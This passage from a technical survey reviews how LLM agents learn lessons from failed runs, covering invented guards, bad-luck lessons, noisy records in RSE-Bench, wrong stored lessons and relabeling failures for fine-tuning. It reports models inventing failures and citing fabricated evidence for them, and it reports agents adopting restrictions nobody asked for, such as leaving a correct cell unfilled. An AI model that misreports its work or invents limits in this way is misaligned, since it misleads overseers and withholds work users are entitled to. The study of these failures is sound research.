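Wang and colleagues then ran the five models in loops of four rounds that could add guards but never remove them. A loop accepted any guard that didn't lower the score, the number of games without a failure. Every game was legal, so the score was 12 out of 12 from the start. The special-rule guard was active in 1 of 60 loops after one round and in 11 after four.

The guard never changes the score in these games, because it has nothing to block. The loop accepts it for that reason, and for the same reason the score can never show that it should go. Since the loop has no way to remove a guard, each invention is permanent. If a loop without the guard has probability *q* of adding it in each round, the probability that it has the guard after *k* rounds is

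$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Wang and colleagues measured *q* at 0.05, which gives 19% after four rounds and would give 64% after 20. The 64% figure is probably too high, because two of the five models never added the guard and new cases fell from seven in the second round to one in the fourth.

The loop's instructions didn't mention failing games, so the third condition above isn't necessary when a model is repeatedly asked for additions. DeepSeek V4 Flash invented nothing in the single proposals but added the guard in 5 of its 12 loops. Asking a model each round what to add may be enough to make it add something.

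A stricter loop accepted only proposals that raised the score. On games with some real failures, the guard was still accepted twice in 60 loops, because the model proposed it together with two useful guards and the three together raised the score from 8 to 12.

The most successful rule required the reflector to name, for each new guard, a game in which that guard would have prevented a failure. Code then checked whether that failure existed. In all 60 loops, this kept out the invented guard and let in both useful ones. The code check was essential because models still proposed the invented guard and cited games to support it. For example, glm-5.1 cited a game in which the agent had played D1 twice. The quotation check in Microsoft's Skill Optimization wouldn't have caught this, because the repeated move is in the trace.

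Allowing models to remove guards would also help, but wrong labels could lead them to remove useful ones. In a separate game, models removed a useless guard 88% of the time when asked to review their guards, and 94% when given an accurate list of each guard's benefit. When the list wrongly showed no benefit for a useful guard, they removed that guard 96% of the time.

The invented guard only added extra code in this experiment. Contrary to glm-5.1's account, it didn't block repeated squares. If it had, it would have done damage by preventing legal moves. An invented rule in an agent's written instructions could do that kind of damage, since the agent may well follow it.

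### Bad luck: Lessons from Luck

Some failures are real but provide almost no evidence about whether the agent made a good decision. A tool that works 85% of the time will sometimes fail, but it is still a good choice if the alternative works 54% of the time. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a lesson written after such a failure would lead a model to choose the worse tool next time.

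The study used 256 invented situations. Each had a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it at the same cost. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. The gap was large enough that one more success or failure couldn't change which tool was better.

For each situation, Nakayashiki wrote a previous run in which the agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or got a temporary error. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using slightly modified instructions from ReasoningBank. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one stored note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was the lesson from the previous run, a lesson from a run with the same choice but the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare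 instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before collecting about 90,000 answers from 11 models.

When the better tool had just failed, models given a stored note with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models given an irrelevant note or a lesson from a success did so 0.4% of the time. Every model had the same log, which included the failure, so the difference came from the stored note.

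Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. One added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same neutral instructions after successes and failures, and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

| Model | Lesson from the failure | Lesson written with the reminder | Lesson written with neutral instructions | Irrelevant note |
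|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
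| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The neutral instructions worked better on average, but neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Both changes might also make an agent slower to abandon a tool that has really broken. The study didn't measure this risk, since all the failures in it were temporary and ignoring them was always right.

Some lessons were reasonable advice that the model later misapplied. After a backup tool failed, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that the agent should try the other backup tool in the same run. In the next run, it used this lesson as a reason to start with the other tool, although that tool had succeeded in only 196 of 365 logged runs, compared with 309 of 365 for the tool that had just failed. In a similar situation, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool.

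Part of the 11.6% may not be a mistake. In half of the situations, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. In those situations, the lesson from the failure raised the rate by only about 4 percentage points compared with a lesson from a success. In the other half, without that note, the increase was 18 points. Switching is more defensible in those cases because a recent error can be a sign that a tool is still down.

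The average loss is also modest. The typical gap between the tools was about 26 points, so choosing the worse one 11.6% of the time lowers the next run's success rate by about 3 points. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the loss would be about 10 points. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lessons led to the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so most of the loss came right after a failure. The study tested a single lesson read once, and an agent that collects many lessons could behave differently. The study also can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

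Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool worked by luck, models chose it again 0.4% of the time when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests, but did not test, that failures and successes had different effects because of ReasoningBank's instructions, which ask the writer why a run failed and how to prevent the failure. That would fit the board game result, where asking about failures helped produce invented ones. The log may also have kept models from choosing the worse tool, because it showed plainly that the tool was worse.

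Without such a log, a lucky success can do more harm. In one run that Ye and colleagues studied, an agent had to check whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh airport. The map website didn't show a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance, added about 30% and correctly answered yes. A model stored this method as a lesson, and agents used it more and more often in later map tasks, where a rough estimate is often not good enough.

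### Checking a failure before learning from it

When a test may be broken, the appropriate check is to audit the test itself. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* lists four things to examine: the reference answer, the grading code, the task description and the environment. It traces most benchmark bugs to vague instructions, where the reference answer follows only one of several reasonable readings. Under the minimum standard in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which covers the maintenance of Terminal-Bench, a solution known to be correct should pass reliably within the agent's time and memory limits. If it doesn't, the agent's failures on that task are poor data for improving prompts or models.

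*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checked 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. Its checker missed most of the deliberately planted defects, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a test is sound. In one medical benchmark, a tool reports changing a patient's record when it has changed nothing, and the grader accepts the report as proof.

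When a logged failure may never have happened, the reflector should have to identify the step that went wrong and the rule or requirement it broke. Code can confirm an illegal move, but a vaguer complaint needs a person or a separate judge. Testing the lesson also helps. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a method that tests each lesson on the kind of task it came from, on tasks at the edge of its scope and on older tasks, and stores it only if the results support it. If the test requires an improvement, a rule against something that never happens shouldn't pass.

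Repeating a failed run can help show whether the failure was bad luck. If a sound choice fails 15% of the time and the failures are independent, it will fail three times in a row only about 0.3% of the time. Repetition won't expose a broken test because, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the defect is present on every rerun. It therefore makes sense to repeat a failed run first, if that is easy and safe, and to audit the test if the run keeps failing. An agent that has sent an invoice or bought a ticket usually can't try again, but a log of earlier runs with the same tool can be used instead.

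## Adding noise to the learning record: RSE-Bench

The failures in the previous section show how one bad record can produce one bad lesson, but not how much worse an agent does overall when part of its learning material is wrong. To measure that, researchers can corrupt a known part of sound material and compare what the agent learns from the original and corrupted versions. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, published in October 2026, does this with a benchmark called RSE-Bench. The corruption imitates ordinary noise rather than an attack, and it never changes a task's goal, correct answer or scoring.

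### Four kinds of noise

*Instruction noise* adds distracting text to the user's request. For example, a request to fill in a spreadsheet column might also include a paragraph about an office reorganisation or a remark about the layout of a different column. An agent that ignores the extra text can do the task as before.

*Evidence noise* puts misleading material in the agent's workspace. In one task, the agent has to filter for lot codes that start with PK, and the noise adds similar data with codes that start with ZX. The correct data stays in place. ALFWorld, the household game, has no files, so the noise there repeats things the agent has already seen.

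*Record noise* damages the trace after the run is scored. A program deletes random blocks of 32 characters until about 25% of the agent's text and the tool results is gone. It doesn't mark the gaps, so the line confirming that a file was saved may be missing when the reflector reads the trace.

*Binding noise* attaches one run's outcome to another run's trace. This can happen in real systems when results arrive late and out of order. Suppose the agent fills in one spreadsheet correctly and overwrites a formula in another. If the two outcomes are swapped, the reflector receives the good trace marked as a failure and the bad one marked as a success.

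Binding noise is most like a wrong error label, because the trace is complete and only the verdict is wrong. With the other three kinds, the outcome still matches what the agent did. A single swap can create both a false failure and a missed failure. Swaps are random, though, unlike a judge's errors, and consistent mistakes are probably harder for a reflector to detect.

### The experiment

RSE-Bench draws its tasks from six existing benchmarks. They cover spreadsheet editing, questions about single-page and multi-page documents, the household game, and two series of office and professional tasks (SkillFlow and ContinualSkillBench) in which later tasks build on earlier ones. Code scores every task, so the scores contain no errors from a judge.

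On each benchmark, the agent goes through 50 learning tasks three times. The system uses 30 other tasks to choose among versions of the lessons, freezes the best version, and tests it on 80 held-out tasks (50 for SkillFlow). The held-out tasks are clean in the main comparison. The researchers ran everything with GPT-5.2 and again with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using the same model as both agent and reflector, and repeated the learning and testing three times.

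RSE-Bench compares three learning methods. ACE adds lessons to a growing list and accepts every addition. SkillOpt edits a skill file in small steps. At each step, a model reads failed and successful traces in groups of up to eight and proposes edits, and a further call ranks them and keeps the best two to four. The edited skill replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the selection tasks. RethinkSkill has a model rewrite the whole skill using a table of results for all 50 learning tasks, with the scores and any reasons the grader gave. It also tests each new version on the selection tasks, but on most of the benchmarks it treats very small changes in score as no change.

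### How much of the gain survives

Clean learning raised the average held-out score by 2.6 to 6.5 points, depending on the method and model. The table shows the gain over the same agent without lessons, in percentage points.

| Method and model | Clean | Instruction noise | Evidence noise | Record noise | Binding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, DeepSeek | 3.3 | 1.4 | −2.0 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| ACE, GPT-5.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | −1.7 | 0.1 |
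| RethinkSkill, DeepSeek | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 3.1 |
| RethinkSkill, GPT-5.2 | 5.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| SkillOpt, DeepSeek | 6.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| SkillOpt, GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of the total clean gain kept | 100% | 42.1% | 25.5% | 34.4% | 35.5% |

The average gain was 4.8 points with clean learning and between 1.2 and 2.0 points with noise. Of the 24 noisy results, 23 were below the matching clean one, so noise almost certainly hurts. The ranking of the four kinds of noise is much less certain, because their average gains differ by less than a point. Some results on individual benchmarks were odd, such as SkillOpt with DeepSeek scoring 12 points higher on ContinualSkillBench when a quarter of each trace was missing.

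Record and binding noise reduced the gain about as much as noise in the tasks themselves did. This is rather surprising, because the agent's actual runs and the selection tasks were both clean. The system still lost about two thirds of the gain, even though it had sound evidence for choosing between versions of the lessons.

On average across the four kinds of noise, SkillOpt kept 53% of its gain, RethinkSkill 21% and ACE 17%. SkillOpt's strict test of each edit may partly explain its lead, though RethinkSkill also tests its changes. SkillOpt also reads several traces together, which may help by reducing the effect of any one wrong outcome.

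### How many outcomes were really wrong?

Binding noise made only some outcomes wrong, because the random delays often left results in their original order. On the spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek, 32 of ACE's 150 learning runs (21%) had the wrong outcome, as did 22 of RethinkSkill's 150 (15%). In 16 of ACE's cases, a successful run appeared as a failure. Because outcomes only changed places, the same number of failed runs must have appeared as successes. In one repetition on SkillFlow, 36 of 150 outcomes (24%) were attached to the wrong trace.

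ACE lost almost all of its gain when about a fifth of its labels were wrong. It scored 79.6% on the spreadsheet tasks with no lessons, 90.0% after clean learning, and 80.0% after learning with mismatched outcomes. RethinkSkill's score did not fall. It was 88.3% after clean learning and 89.2% with the noise. Two methods on one benchmark are too few to show how harm grows with the share of wrong labels.

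A method whose score holds steady under noise may have resisted the noise or thrown away everything it learned, so ACE's 80.0% doesn't necessarily mean that bad lessons cancelled out good ones. In one repetition that the researchers examined closely, the list that won on the selection tasks was the empty one ACE had started with, so the agent took the final test without any lessons. On SkillFlow with GPT-5.2, three of the four noisy versions of ACE also ended with the empty list.

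A stronger model reduces the damage. With GPT-5.5, ACE's spreadsheet score rose from 88.8% to 95.0% after learning without added noise and to 91.3% with binding noise, but evidence noise still removed the whole gain.

Learning from clean runs can also do harm. ACE with GPT-5.2 scored 45.0% on the spreadsheet tasks before learning and 40.8% afterwards, although every outcome label it learned from was correct. The difference is about three tasks out of 80, but it shows that correct labels don't guarantee useful lessons. Lessons from clean runs can also fail under noise. When the researchers added instruction noise to the held-out spreadsheet tasks, DeepSeek scored 83.8% with no lessons and 77.5% with ACE's lessons from clean runs. Lessons learned under the same noise lowered the score further, to 71.3%.

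### How noise becomes a lesson

In one spreadsheet task, the agent did everything right, but binding noise gave the run a failing score from another task. The reflector accepted the score, generated an explanation for the failure, and used it to justify two additions to ACE's list. This invented failure came from a wrong record, unlike those in the board game experiment. ACE gives the reflector no way to report that a trace and its outcome seem mismatched.

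Gaps in the trace led to a different mistake. The reflector often blamed the failure on garbled or cut-off output and wrote lessons about not trusting tools. A keyword search found such complaints in 63% of its comments on damaged spreadsheet traces and 7% of its comments on intact ones. The tools had worked properly, so these lessons took up space without helping with later tasks.

After ACE learned from tasks in cluttered workbooks, its list of lessons included an instruction to leave alone any worksheet that the task didn't name. This is reasonable when someone has added irrelevant sheets. But on a clean held-out task, the agent calculated the correct value and put it in a spare column, apparently because it thought the correct location was off limits. The agent had cited a lesson of this kind, but nobody reran the task without the lesson to confirm that it caused the mistake.

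Bad advice is also hard to delete on its own. One lesson from the cluttered workbooks combined a useful habit with advice that only made sense because of the clutter. The agent cited it on 75 of the 80 held-out tasks and got 56 of those right. ACE stores and removes whole lessons, so deleting the bad advice would also delete the useful habit.

### Keeping, removing or correcting a wrong lesson

The RSE-Bench results compare whole sets of lessons, while *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of single lessons known to be wrong. It focuses on mistakes that an agent makes during a run and then defends when it writes the lesson. Suppose an airline doesn't accept travel certificates as payment for booking changes. An agent tries to pay with one, the system refuses, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It stores advice to reorder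 the steps and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment.

Zhu and colleagues picked held-out retail tasks on which the agent normally retrieved a lesson that human annotators had confirmed was wrong. They ran these tasks with the lesson unchanged, with the lesson removed, and with its false claim replaced by a correct one. Everything else the agent retrieved stayed the same. Each condition had 60 runs.

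| The wrong lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the same error in 30% of runs even without the lesson, so the lesson strengthened an existing tendency. That probably explains why correcting the lesson worked better than removing it. A correction removes the bad advice and also warns the agent against the error.

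The cases were selected because they contained a wrong lesson, so the 25-point difference between keeping the lesson and correcting it doesn't apply to tasks in general. The 60 runs may also include several attempts at the same task. Even if they were 60 separate tasks, a gap as large as the one between keeping the lesson and removing it would arise by chance about one time in ten. A gap as large as the one between keeping and correcting it would arise by chance much less often.

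### Checking lessons before they are stored

Zhu and colleagues propose Execute-Distill-Verify, a method that aims to keep wrong lessons from being stored. Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four traces with the task's rules and the tools' responses, and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the system stores it only if both approve. None of the three models sees the correct answer or the official score, so a mismatched outcome like those in RSE-Bench couldn't mislead them directly.

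Human annotators judged the proposals from a set of retail tasks, and the table compares ways of choosing among them.

| Lessons stored | Share of stored lessons that are correct | Correct lessons kept | Wrong lessons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 80.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Those reviewer A approves | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Those reviewer B approves | 91.7% | 88.0% | 68.0% |
| Those both approve | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.0% |

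If 80 of 100 proposed lessons were correct, the full check would store about 66 of them and reject about 14. It would also store about two wrong lessons. Individually, the two reviewers approved 40% and 32% of the wrong lessons. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons. They both approved 12%, so they seem to make largely different mistakes.

The effect on the agent was smaller. Adding the check raised success on retail tasks from 87.1% to 88.6%, but the lessons came from those same tasks. On held-out tasks in three customer-service areas, the whole method averaged 85.1%, compared with 76.4% without lessons and 81.1% for a version of ReasoningBank that also compares four traces. The held-out figures don't show how much the check contributed.

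The reviewers only read the existing traces and never rerun a task to see whether a lesson helps. They are also the models that did the task, so they may approve a mistake they both made. The review prompt also puts stored lessons in the same field as the official rules, so a wrong lesson that got through earlier could help a similar one pass.

### The lesson "return N/A"

A lesson that sounds correct can still do a lot of damage. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system for agents that tries each task eight times and compares the attempts. They ran an early version on WebArena's copy of GitLab. One task was to find repositories with more than 100 stars that the user had contributed to. There were none, so the expected answer was "N/A".

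In that version, the model that wrote the lessons could see the expected answer. It wrote that the agent should return N/A if no repository exceeded the threshold. That is true, but it doesn't tell the agent how to check. The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered N/A each time, although some repositories met the conditions. All eight attempts failed on all three tasks.

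Song and colleagues later changed the system in two ways. It no longer treated lucky successes as good examples, and it no longer showed the expected answer to the model that wrote the lessons. The agent's new lesson was to open its own projects, sort them by stars and verify the counts, and it then succeeded at the same three tasks in all eight attempts. They caution that, with both changes made at once, the comparison can't show which one made the difference.

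The benchmark's grader accepted some lucky successes, which are runs that succeeded for the wrong reasons. For example, when the expected answer was N/A, it could accept a run that had given no answer. The researchers used a judge to look for lucky successes, and it flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted runs. In 345 of those, the agent had never given an answer. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of 94 flagged runs. Lucky successes are missed failures, and a system that learns from successes will treat them as examples to follow.

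Replacing the judge with the grader's plain success and failure labels lowered the success rate on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. The drop was largest on the map website, which had the most lucky successes. But the change also removed the judge's written explanations of ordinary failures, so lucky successes may account for only part of the drop.

### Errors that outlive the lesson

Deleting a wrong lesson may not get rid of the error. Suppose the retail agent has stored a lesson to charge the $5 cancellation fee every time, although the shop waives it for out-of-stock items. The agent follows the lesson in 50 runs before a developer notices and deletes it. The traces of those runs are still stored, and they all show the agent charging $5. A reflector that reads them later may well conclude that the fee always applies and write the same lesson again.

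Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They found associations between earlier lessons and lessons that models wrote later, but describe these only as consistent with errors being passed on through traces. A model that tends to misread a certain kind of task could also write the same wrong lesson twice without being influenced by the first.

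As a remedy, they suggest storing only traces and outcomes. For each new task, a model uses relevant traces to write temporary guidance, which the system later discards. A selector uses results on similar tasks to decide whether the model should write guidance and, if so, whether it should describe successful actions, outline a plan or warn against past mistakes.

They tested this on three benchmarks with three models. Averaged over all nine combinations, the success rate on held-out tasks was 41% for a basic agent, 49% with stored lessons, 54% with stored traces and 60% with temporary guidance. Some of the gain from temporary guidance may come from the selector, which the other methods didn't have. Stored lessons still did better than none, so the paper's title is a little more negative than its results.

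Replacing old lessons can also work. In a series of 400 coding tasks, Song and colleagues found that ReasoningBank and another memory method helped at first but eventually did worse than using no memory. ReasoningBank had collected 665 entries by then. Wrong lessons could explain the decline, but new entries might also have crowded out useful ones. At the end, the full version of Hippo, which adds lessons and replaces outdated or conflicting ones, solved 82% of a set of unseen tasks. A version that only added lessons solved 66%.

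Storing traces instead of lessons doesn't remove the need for correct labels. Wang and colleagues point out that errors can still return through the traces, and their method relies on outcomes to decide which traces to imitate. In an older study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave agents similar past runs as examples and found that the agents tended to copy them, including their mistakes. The table shows the success rates of two agents under different rules for which runs to store. The agents mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

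| Runs in memory | Questions about health records | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% |
| Every new run added | 13.0% | 32.5% |
| New runs that a model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| New runs that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% |

Adding every run was worse than adding none. Using a model's judgment to select runs helped a great deal on health records, but on driving it was still worse than adding none. The exact figures are dated, since current models are better judges and may copy less blindly. But the last two rows differ only in label accuracy, and the gap between them was 7.5 points in one case and 13.9 in the other.

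## Fine-tuning on failed runs: AgentHER

Developers can train the model on failed runs instead of writing lessons from them. But supervised fine-tuning on the York run would teach the model to read 05/06 as 6 May. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Are failed agent traces actually usable as fine-tuning data?* describes a failed trace as good evidence of where behaviour went wrong, but "not automatically a good label".

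Developers can avoid this problem by changing the request, since the York run would be a success for a user who wanted to travel on 6 May. They can also pair the run with one that booked the right day and train the model to prefer the correct run. Or they can correct the faulty search and train the model on the corrected step.

### Does imitating failures always hurt?

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a stronger model's coding runs. After training on 5,000 successful runs, Qwen solved 30.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Adding 5,000 failed runs to the training data lowered this to 28.5%.

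Other experiments found the opposite. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on 5,700 command-line runs, more than half of them failures, and it scored 15.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It scored 10.1% when trained on only the 2,300 successes, and 12.4% when trained on a subset of the same size that wasn't limited to successes. The gap between those two lower scores is only two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so most of the drop from 15.7% may come from having less data. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result, with 12.4% for all runs and 5.1% for successes only. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), however, keeping the failures made almost no difference on easier tasks and lowered the score on harder ones from 55.4% to 53.2%.

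A strong model's failed run contains many good steps, which is probably why a weaker model can benefit from it. Slinko and colleagues checked 20 runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. Training a model to avoid whole failed runs is a bad idea for the same reason. When Cheng and colleagues tried it, the score fell to 9.0%, which they attribute to punishing the correct steps along with the wrong ones.

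Slinko and colleagues addressed this by having Claude Sonnet 4 mark the harmful steps. The student model still reads those steps during training, so it can learn how the agent recovered, but it isn't trained to reproduce them. This raised the score to 32.2%. The marks were poor, as the restart experiment above would suggest. Compared with human labels, Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it marked were not harmful. When the researchers also removed marked steps from the successful runs, the score dropped to 29.4%, probably because many of those steps were sound.

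The gain over training on successes alone is only 1.3 points, close to the 1.1-point average difference between two models trained the same way with different random seeds. Repeated training on failed runs alone gave a similar gain, from 28.5% to 29.7%, so the effect is probably real but small. Marking the steps cost $660 for 5,000 runs.

Some developers go further and replace the faulty step. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers used a preliminary version of the model to find decisions in failed runs that were likely to cause failure, then collected corrected actions for similar situations. In an example from *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a repair model replaced an overly broad search with precise ones and reached the right answer.

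A correction is useful only if someone knows what the right step was. The forum reply suggests training on mechanical errors, such as a missing field, and on failures where a test, a person or a successful retry confirms the fix. It suggests keeping the rest for evaluation. The York run belongs in evaluation because its trace doesn't show which date was right.

### How AgentHER relabels a run

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, avoids the need for a correction by changing the request. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method in reinforcement learning. A program that misses its goal learns from the attempt as if the state it reached had been the goal all along. AgentHER does the same with written requests:

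1. It assigns the failure to one of six types, such as an incomplete task or a tool error, and gives the run a weight between 0 and 1. It discards runs with nothing useful in them and runs with a weight below 0.3, such as those where the agent invented tool results.
2. A model lists what the agent actually found or did, using only facts that appear in the tool results.
3. A model writes a new request that the run satisfies and rates its own confidence. If the confidence is too low, it can try again, up to three attempts in total.
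4. A different model reads the trace and must also be confident that the run fully satisfies the new request. A fallback can accept a request with slightly lower confidence without this check.
5. Ordinary code turns the run and its new request into training data.

GPT-4o mini wrote the requests and Qwen2.5-72B checked them. The failed runs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Ding fine-tuned GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5. All of these models predate 2026, and current agents fail less often and in less obvious ways.

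In one of Ding's two worked examples, a user wanted to know which of their open issues in a GitLab project had not been updated for 30 days, and what labels those issues had. The agent opened a list of 11 open issues with labels and dates, then filtered for issues updated in the last 30 days. The filter returned 8 issues, and the agent answered that there were 8 open issues, all recent, and no stale ones.

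AgentHER found that no issue met the user's condition and gave the run a weight of 0.82. A model wrote a new request, which was to list all open issues assigned to the user in that project, with their labels and last-updated dates. That model had a confidence of 0.86 and the checking model had a confidence of 0.91, so the run became a training example of success.

It shouldn't have. If 8 of the 11 issues were recent, the other three were stale, so the agent's answer was wrong and AgentHER misdiagnosed the failure. The run doesn't satisfy the new request either, because the answer never lists the 11 issues. Both models apparently checked that the information was in the trace but not that the agent had given it to the user.

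The other example is more convincing. The agent couldn't find a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu and late Sunday hours. The new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, which is close to what the agent found.

Even when the new request suits the run, the agent's reasoning stays the same. If AgentHER relabeled the York run as a request to travel on 6 May, the training text would still contain the misread date.

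### Gains, label quality and cost

Ding tested on 200 held-out WebArena tasks and on ToolBench, where agents call online services. Each cell gives the WebArena success rate first and the ToolBench rate second.

| Model | Failed runs, original requests | Successes only | AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0% / 61.4% | 22.3% / 67.8% | 29.9% / 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.6% / 68.9% | 29.9% / 75.4% | 37.7% / 83.5% |
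| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% / 54.8% | 17.8% / 61.2% | 26.5% / 72.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% / 52.9% | 16.4% / 58.3% | 24.8% / 69.0% |

AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 points, and the best competing method by 3.0 to 6.2. Training on the same failed runs with their original requests did worse than training on successes alone, which is good evidence that the new requests matter.

To check the new labels, three doctoral students judged whether sampled runs satisfied their new requests. Of the pairs that had passed both models, they accepted 97.1% on WebArena and 96.0% on ToolBench. Without the second model, the figures were 94.1% and 92.3%. The WebArena figures correspond to 4 wrong labels out of 137 with the second model and 10 out of 169 without it, so its benefit is uncertain. The students also accepted more than a third of the pairs that the confidence filter had rejected,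 so AgentHER discards some good data.

Ding then removed one control at a time, using Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena.

| Version | Success rate | Wrong new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 26.5% | 2.9% |
| One model does both checks | 26.0% | 4.4% |
| No second check | 25.7% | 5.9% |
| No severity weights | 25.0% | 4.3% |
| No failure classification | 23.8% | 7.5% |
| No confidence filter | 22.3% | 15.0% |
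| Random new requests | 20.4% | not measured |
| Successes only | 17.8% | not applicable |

Without the confidence filter, 15% of the labels were wrong and about half of the gain disappeared. But results depend on more than the share of wrong labels. Dropping the severity weights hurt results more than dropping the second check, even though fewer labels were wrong without the weights than without the check.

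The model trained on runs with random requests still did better than the one trained on successes only, even though those requests didn't match the runs at all. Some of AgentHER's gain may therefore come from extra practice with the websites, which doesn't require correct labels.

The gains also depend on what went wrong. On WebArena, incomplete runs added 11.0 points, while runs with tool errors added only 2.0, since a crash leaves little to relabel. When Ding repeated the process with failures from the newly trained model, the success rate rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then to 28.2%. AgentHER also accepted fewer runs each time, which suggests that fewer of a stronger agent's failures will be usable.

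Relabeling 3,000 traces took 26 minutes and cost $2.98 after discounts for batch processing and repeated text. Ding lists another $4.20 for training Qwen2.5-7B, but the stated 4.4 hours on eight processors at $1.05 an hour each would cost about $37. Even at that price, the method is cheap if the traces already exist.

### What a swapped pair does

In the most common form of preference training, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), each pair has a better run *y*⁺ and a worse run *y*⁻ at the same request *x*. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, the margin is

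$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

This is positive if training has raised the probability of the better run relative to the worse one. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

At the start *m* is zero, and the loss is 0.69 whichever run is labeled "better". Suppose training raises β*m* to 2, which lowers the loss to 0.13. If the labels of this pair were swapped, the margin would change sign and the loss would be 2.13. A swapped pair pulls the model in the wrong direction more strongly as the model learns the right order. Here the strength of that pull is 0.88, compared with 0.12 in the right direction from the correctly labeled pair.

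The two strengths always add up to 1. For a simplified class of models, this means that swapping a pair shifts its pull by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows. If a fifth of otherwise identical pairs are swapped, the pulls balance when β*m* is about 1.39. The model still prefers the better run, but less strongly than it would with correct labels.

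### Correcting for a known swap rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias by computing the loss for both orders of every pair. If a share *e* of the pairs is swapped at random, the corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1-e}{1-2e}\,L(\text{as labeled}) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,L(\text{reversed})$$

For *e* = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. In the example above, the corrected loss is

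- 1.33 × 0.13 − 0.33 × 2.13 = −0.54 if the label is right
- 1.33 × 2.13 − 0.33 × 0.13 = 2.79 if the label is swapped.

Since 80% of the labels are right, the average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, the same as the loss with a correct label. The correction cancels the effect of the swapped pairs only on average, without identifying them, so it needs many pairs, and more as *e* rises. At *e* = 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2. At 0.5 the formula divides by zero because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the labels are then pure noise.

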